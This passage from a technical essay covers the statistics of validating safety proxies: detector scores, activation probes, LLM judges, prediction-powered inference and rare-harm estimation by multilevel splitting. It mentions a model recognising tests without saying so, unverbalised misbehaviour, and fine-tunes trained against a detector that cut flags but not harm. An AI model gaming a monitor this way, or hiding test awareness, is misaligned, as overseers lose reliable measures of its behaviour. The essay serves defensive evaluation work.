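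Ranking prompts for one model is level 2 evidence, in medicine's terms. The tests of malicious-prompt and deception probes described here measure how well scores separate labelled examples, not whether fine-tunes that lower the scores also reduce harmful behaviour. Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing this with their fine-tuned models, whose behaviour changed while the score did not. Training a model to lower a probe's score can also break any link between the score and behaviour.

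In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's activations in words, rather than score them, and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it would have found this only if someone had thought to look for it. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truth, so a description could help the second model reconstruct the activations and still mislead a human reader. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods.

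In December 2026, Lindsey reported that over the past year the team had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 18 months, including monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words. Lindsey calls it increasingly urgent to evaluate, improve and deploy methods that read activations. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits.

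## How to test a proxy, and how to use one that is imperfect

The detectors and probes described so far come mostly with level 2 evidence, from single cases. A developer can collect level 1 evidence, from many interventions, far more easily than a drug company can, because the developer can finish any run and then repeat it after the intervention with the same prompt and seed. A validation study has six steps:

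1. Define the final outcome, the proxy and the decision that the proxy will inform.
2. Collect interventions of several kinds, including some that should fail.
3. Let every run finish, with and without each intervention, and measure the effects on both the proxy and the outcome.
4. Fit the relation between the two sets of effects.
5. Use the fitted relation to predict the effect of an intervention that the fit left out.
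6. List the changes that will require a repeat of the study.

### Starting from the decision

A proxy can be a good guide to one decision and a bad guide to another that uses the same scores. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, show this with several invented cases. One of them carries over to a generator that receives equal numbers of two kinds of prompt. An expensive safeguard has these effects, in percentage points:

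| Prompts | Fall in flagged outputs | Fall in harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 5 | 1 |
| Coding | 3 | 3 |

The proxy correctly shows that the safeguard helps with both kinds of prompt. But a developer who can apply the safeguard to only half of the prompts would follow the proxy and choose fiction, where the safeguard cuts harm by 1 point, over the other kind, where it cuts harm by 3. Choosing prompts at random would cut harm by 2 points on average. Xu and colleagues therefore judge a surrogate by its regret, which is how much worse the outcome is when decisions are based on S rather than Y.

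Even when S and Y are highly correlated, a treatment can move them in opposite directions. In another of their cases, S and Y both depend on a background trait, much as a detector's score and an image's harmfulness might both depend on the prompt's topic. As that dependence grows, the correlation approaches 1, yet the treatment still raises S by one unit and lowers Y by one unit for everyone.

### Choosing interventions and measuring their effects

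The collection should include interventions that work in different ways, such as fine-tunes, concept erasure, new samplers and the removal of training data. It should also include some that are expected to leave harm unchanged, such as a fine-tune that only alters image style, to test whether the proxy changes anyway. If every intervention cuts the proxy by about the same amount, the points on the graph will lie in a narrow band and any line fitted to them will be unreliable.

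Early stopping has to be off during the study, because stopped runs have no outcome to measure. The people who label the outputs should not know which version of the model produced them or how the proxy scored them.

Reusing prompts and seeds makes the estimate of each effect more precise. Suppose 10% of outputs are harmful before a fine-tune and 8% after it, with 1,000 runs of each version. If the two versions answer different prompts, the 95% interval for the drop in harmful outputs runs from −0.5 to 4.5 percentage points. If they share prompts and seeds, and 30 outputs become harmless while 10 become harmful, the interval narrows to between 0.8 and 3.2 points.

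Stijven and Gilbert distinguish the true effects in each trial from the estimated ones. This matters when the effects are small, because S and Y are estimated from the same runs and their chance errors tend to be correlated. If the runs after a fine-tune happen to include few harmful images, flags and harm will both seem to have fallen. Across many weak interventions, such errors could by themselves create a correlation between the estimated effects. A developer can prevent this by measuring the effect on the proxy with half of the prompts and the effect on harm with the other half, although random error will then make the correlation look weaker than it is.

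### Predicting an intervention that the fit left out

Here are invented results for five interventions, in percentage points:

| Intervention | Fall in the proxy | Fall in harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 5 |
| C | 30 | 5 |
| D | 40 | 9 |
| E | 50 | 4 |

Across the first four interventions, the effects on the proxy and on harm have a correlation of 0.94. The best-fit line has a slope of 0.21 and passes through zero, so it predicts that intervention E will cut harm by 10.5 points, but harm falls by only 4. E is a fine-tune that trained the generator against the detector's score, so it acted directly on the proxy, and much of the fall in the proxy does not reflect safer images. Including E lowers the correlation to 0.50.

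The correlation of 0.94 gave the developer less reason for confidence than it might seem, because it came from only four interventions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.18 to above 0.99. The 95% prediction interval for E runs from 2.6 to 18.4 points, which includes the observed result of 4. Four interventions are too few to show clearly that a prediction failed, and a successful prediction would also have been weak evidence. In this example, the best reason to think that E broke the relation is knowledge of how E works.

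A larger study should hold out whole kinds of intervention to test whether the prediction works for a new kind. If it contained ten ordinary fine-tunes and ten that trained against the detector, it would leave out all ten of one kind together. Leaving out one at a time would keep nine similar ones in the fit, and the prediction might look good only because of them.

The developer may exclude interventions like E only under a rule that can be applied without knowing Y, such as "the proxy is not valid for models trained against it". Anyone can apply that rule to a new model before measuring harm. A rule that excludes outliers, meaning interventions where the prediction failed, would be useless because applying it requires the finished outputs.

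Hsiao and Parast's method could use the same results to estimate the probability that the next intervention will do harm despite improving the proxy. They resample whole studies to see how uncertain this estimate is. With five interventions, it would be very uncertain.

### Training a proxy to predict effects

If a proxy fails this test, a developer might train a better one. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual approach, regressing Y on everything measured earlier, can go wrong. For example, prompts for horror art may produce pictures that are both dark and violent. A score trained to predict violence will then give weight to darkness, so a fine-tune that only brightens pictures will seem to make them less violent.

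Choosing a score whose average effect matches the average effect on Y is too easy. If a fine-tune cuts harm by 5 points and raises brightness by 2 units, then brightness multiplied by −2.5 matches perfectly. Margueritte and colleagues instead look for a function f of the early measurements whose effects match within each type of case x:

minimise the average over x of [effect on Y at x − effect on f(S) at x]²

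Their best method predicted effects on the outcome better than established methods in simulations and in data from a real experiment. But it assumes a version of Prentice's condition, and if the intervention affects Y directly, no function of S can be an optimal surrogate. A learned proxy therefore needs the same held-out test as any other proxy.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Sometimes a decision cannot wait for 25 interventions. Vaccine developers have a similar problem with group B streptococcus. It causes invasive disease in about one to three of every thousand newborns, so a trial that counted cases would have to be very large. Gilbert, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Surrogate Endpoint Based Provisional Approval Causal Roadmap*, propose approving such a vaccine provisionally on the basis of antibody levels. They estimate a cautious lower limit for the benefit, which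 explicitly allows for an imperfect surrogate and for differences between the people in the earlier surrogate studies and those in the new trial. Provisional approval also commits the company to later studies of the disease itself.

A developer could do the same for a safety fine-tune. Suppose the proxy predicts a 9-point fall in harm, with a lower limit of 5. The developer subtracts 2 points from that limit to allow for kinds of harm the proxy misses, and 1.5 because the model is newer than those in the validation study. That leaves a fall of at least 1.5 points, which may be enough for a provisional release with a deadline for labelling finished outputs. The allowances are judgements, so the developer should set them before seeing the result.

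### When to repeat the study

A proxy needs revalidation when the base model, sampler, guidance setting, or definition of harm changes, or when the detector is retrained. It also needs revalidation before use on a new kind of intervention, because the interventions in the earlier validation don't represent the new one, and after any training that rewards a lower score, even if the developer did not intend to deceive the detector.

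Other changes happen without anyone deciding on them, as users find new ways to phrase requests and the mix of topics shifts. Labelling a small random sample of finished outputs every week, or for every new version, can show when the proxy's earlier relation to those outputs no longer holds. A fixed date for revalidating the proxy is a poor safeguard against such changes.

### Auditing an automated judge

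Evaluators of chatbots face the same problem when they use one language model to grade another's answers. The answers are complete, so the grade is not an intermediate-step proxy, but it is still a cheap substitute for a more expensive judgement. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, treat such a judge explicitly as a surrogate endpoint. They label a small sample of one model's answers and fit a function f that converts the judge's score S into an expected value of Y. For each further model they label another small sample and test whether

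average of [Y − f(S)] = 0

If the average error is clearly different from zero, they recalibrate or decline to report an absolute figure for that model. Requiring an average error near zero is a weaker condition than Prentice's, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A stricter audit would check the average error separately in ten bands of the score.

They tried the procedure on 4,961 prompts with five systems, one of which was instructed to be unhelpful. The calibration held for the ordinary systems but overrated the unhelpful one by 0.31 on average, an error the audit caught. When the researchers used the judge's raw scores without adjustment, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions. After calibration and correction, about 95% of the intervals did. With expensive labels for only 5% of answers, the method ranked 99% of pairs of systems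 correctly at a fourteenth of the cost. The expensive labels came from GPT-5, so the test shows how well a cheap model can substitute for an expensive one, not how well either agrees with people.

Landesberg and Narayan also tried to avoid generating new answers by reweighting old ones from another system. This ranked pairs no better than guessing, because the old system had rarely produced the kinds of answers typical of the new systems. A developer should likewise expect to need fresh outputs from each new version.

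This kind of audit would quickly have exposed the fine-tune that cut flags by 75% without reducing harm. The old error rates implied that 12.5% of its outputs were harmful, but the true figure was 35%. Auditing 100 randomly chosen outputs would have shown an average error of about 22.5 percentage points, give or take 9.

### Correcting a proxy with a few labels

Once a random sample of labels exists, it can do more than accept or reject the proxy. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use it to correct the proxy's average. If N runs have only a proxy score and n others also have a label, then

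estimated harm rate = (average of S over the N runs) + (average of Y − S over the n labelled runs)

The labelled runs show the proxy's average error, and correcting the proxy-based estimate by that amount removes the bias, however bad the proxy is. Survey statisticians have long called this the difference estimator.

Suppose a detector flags 2.0% of 100,000 runs. In another 1,000 runs that someone finished and labelled, it missed 14 harmful outputs and raised 8 false alarms. The average error is (14 − 8) / 1,000, or 0.6%, so the corrected estimate is 2.6%. Its standard error is

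√[Var(Y − S) / n + Var(S) / N] = 0.47 percentage points

If the detector flagged 20 of the 1,000 labelled runs, 12 of them correctly, then 26 of the 1,000 outputs were harmful. The labels alone would also have given 2.6%, with a standard error of 0.50 percentage points. The 100,000 extra scores add about as much precision as another 140 labels would.

The gain is small because the detector is not accurate enough. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for when the correction improves on labels alone. When the flag is yes/no and only a small share of runs is labelled, the share of harmful outputs must be at least 50 percentage points higher among flagged runs than among unflagged ones. In the example the shares are 60% and 1.4%, which barely meets this requirement. A detector whose flags are mostly false alarms, as is common when harm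 is rare, would make the estimate less precise than labels alone.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that prevents this loss by multiplying the proxy by a weight λ in both terms. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and a good choice of λ makes it at least as precise as the labels alone. Here the best weight is about 0.58, which lowers the standard error to 0.43. With a much better detector, one with 90% recall and 90% precision, each label would be as informative as about five labels alone.

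Song and colleagues list three conditions for these methods: the labelled runs must be a random sample of the same population as the rest, the proxy must be available for every run, and the proxy must not have been trained on the labelled runs. Training it on those runs makes the confidence intervals too narrow, because the proxy looks more accurate on examples it was trained on. A developer comparing two versions of a model needs a labelled sample from each, so that the correction works even if the proxy's errors differ between versions.

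### Finishing some of the stopped runs

If a service stops every flagged run, the labelled runs are no longer a random sample. Song and colleagues show that when the chance that an outcome is missing depends on the outcome itself, every method they tried, including an analysis of the labels alone, gives biased results.

A service can estimate how many stopped runs would have produced unsafe images by finishing a random sample of them out of users' sight. In the earlier example, the service stopped 600 of 10,000 runs and released 20 unsafe images. Suppose it finishes 60 of the 600, chosen at random, and 45 produce unsafe images. Each finished run represents ten stopped runs, so about 450 of the 600 would have produced unsafe images. Adding the 20 released images gives an estimated total of 470, with a 95% interval from about 410 to 530.

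After the fine-tune, the service stopped 300 runs and again released 20 unsafe images. If it finishes 60 of the stopped runs and 21 produce unsafe images, the estimated total is (21/60 × 300) + 20 = 125 unsafe images, with an interval from about 90 to 160. The fine-tune has clearly reduced the number of unsafe images. In the first period, the service kept 90% of the computation savings from early stopping.

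The sampling rates can differ as long as they are known. Landesberg and Narayan divide each labelled error by the probability of choosing that case, so a service could finish one flagged run in ten and label one released image in a hundred. A computer has to choose the cases at random, because if staff pick the runs that look interesting, nobody knows the probabilities and the errors can't be weighted correctly.

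With agents, the developer can finish flagged runs only in a sandbox, where the agent may behave differently.

### What a small sample costs and what it buys

Evaluators can usually finish and label a sample of outputs, even if they turned to proxies because doing so for every output would take too much time and compute. On Z-Image, the slowest generator in the CSTI tests, a complete picture took 62 seconds, so 1,000 pictures would take about 17 hours on the same hardware. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each picture could label them all in under three hours.

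Other outputs take longer to check. If an expert needs half an hour to check one answer about chemistry, 100 answers take 50 hours. The table shows what evaluators can conclude from samples of different sizes.

| Finished outputs labelled | Margin of error if 35% are harmful | Upper limit on the harm rate if none is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9 points | 3% |
| 300 | ±5 points | 1% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 0.3% |
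| 3,000 | ±2 points | 0.1% |

A hundred outputs are enough to catch a large failure of the proxy when harm is common, but they cannot show that a harm is rare. A service with a million requests a day could produce nearly a thousand harmful outputs daily even if a random sample of 3,000 contained none. Random sampling is therefore the wrong method for rare harms.

### Rare harms and multilevel splitting

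*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that when a behaviour's probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n outputs will almost always contain no examples, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Realistic prompts do not solve this. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulations of deployment can estimate how common a behaviour is, but lose resolution as it becomes rarer.

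Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into several more common ones. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), which applies the method to neural networks, credits it to Kahn and Harris in 1951. If a score has to pass the levels L₁, L₂, and so on up to L_K before harm occurs, then

P(harm) = P(reach L₁) · P(reach L₂ | reached L₁) · … · P(reach L_K | reached L_K₋₁)

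A harm with a probability of one in 100,000 might require five such steps, each with a 10% chance. An evaluator starts 1,000 runs, keeps the 100 or so that reach the first level, copies them until there are 1,000 again, and continues from there. In the ideal case, five rounds give an estimate with a standard error of about 21% of its value. Plain sampling would need more than two million complete runs for the same precision. *SCARCE* (2026) gives a similar comparison for a related method, which needs roughly 100,000 samples instead of 10 million for an event this rare.

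Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a version of the idea to unfinished text. They generate many answers at once and pause at checkpoints, where they group the partial answers by a score, give each group about the same number of places, and fill those places with copies of the group's answers. Each answer carries a weight, and the final estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers.

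A bad score cannot bias this estimate. Take a partial answer with weight w in a group whose total weight is W, and suppose the group receives m places. Each place goes to this answer with probability w/W and carries a weight of W/m. The answer's expected total weight after copying is therefore

m · (w / W) · (W / m) = w

which is what it was before. The proxy decides only where to spend the computation.

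An imperfect proxy can still allocate samples badly. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 partial answers score as dangerous, and that each group is allotted 500 copies. Each copy in the dangerous group has a weight of 0.00002, and each copy in the other group has a weight of 0.00198. If the harm comes from the dangerous group, the estimate sums many small contributions and varies little between repetitions. If the score is wrong and the harm comes from the other group, most repetitions find nothing, and an occasional one finds a single harmful answer, which adds about 0.2 percentage points to the estimate.

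Liu and colleagues tested several scores on a small model that writes children's stories, for a prompt where about 1.2 stories in 100,000 turned toxic. They repeated each test 40 times with 14,336 stories. The last column shows how many plain samples each story was worth.

| Score that guided the copying | Estimates of exactly zero | Worth in plain samples |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 91% | 0.18 |
| Toxicity of the text so far | 6% | 0.38 |
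| Model's activations at first, toxicity later | 3% | 2.16 |

Sampling with the toxicity score nearly always produced some toxic stories, but the estimates varied so much that plain sampling would have been better. The score measures only the text so far, and the opening of a story seldom shows what will follow. Using activations for the early checkpoints helped, but only by a factor of about two, far below the ideal.

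In a further test, Llama-3.1-8B answered harmful requests. For disinformation and hate speech, where 2.6% and 3.8% of its answers were harmful, splitting's estimates varied at least as much as estimates from plain sampling would have. For illegal goods, where only 0.25% of answers were harmful, they varied less than half as much as plain sampling's would have. The test had only five repetitions, but the pattern makes sense because splitting helps little when harm is common enough for plain sampling to measure.

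The method also remains fairly accurate when the definition of harm changes. For another prompt, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after generating the stories, which made toxic stories more than six times as common. The existing weighted stories still gave estimates within 14% of the new rate. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling method, which had targeted the old threshold, underestimated the new rate by 58% because it had rarely generated stories that were toxic only under the new definition.

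*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) states the main condition for splitting, which is that an evaluator must be able to save a run partway through and resume it with fresh randomness. This rules out deterministic image samplers, because every copy would end in the same picture. The continuations must also come from the model under test. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply splitting to a language model's activations, but they draw new activations from a distribution they fitted. Their estimates are therefore unbiased only to the extent that the fitted distribution matches the real one. Because copies share their early steps, an evaluator should repeat the whole procedure several times to see how much the estimate varies.

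*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) combines copying with steering for diffusion models. At every denoising step, the method pushes the noisy states towards the rare event, then adjusts each state's weight by the ratio of the step's probability without the push to its probability with it. The estimate is unbiased even if the steering is poor. The method requires a random sampler whose steps are simple enough for that ratio to be computed exactly, which excludes some widely used samplers. On a model that imitates a climate simulator, it estimated the probability of extreme heat and drought 9 to 1,413 times faster than plain sampling, for events with probabilities from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000.

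These tests did not involve unsafe images. An evaluator who used the method to study unsafe images would probably need an automatic classifier to decide which finished images count as harmful, because the steering needs a numerical score. Reweighting would correct for the steering but not for the classifier's mistakes, so people would still have to label a random sample of the finished images.
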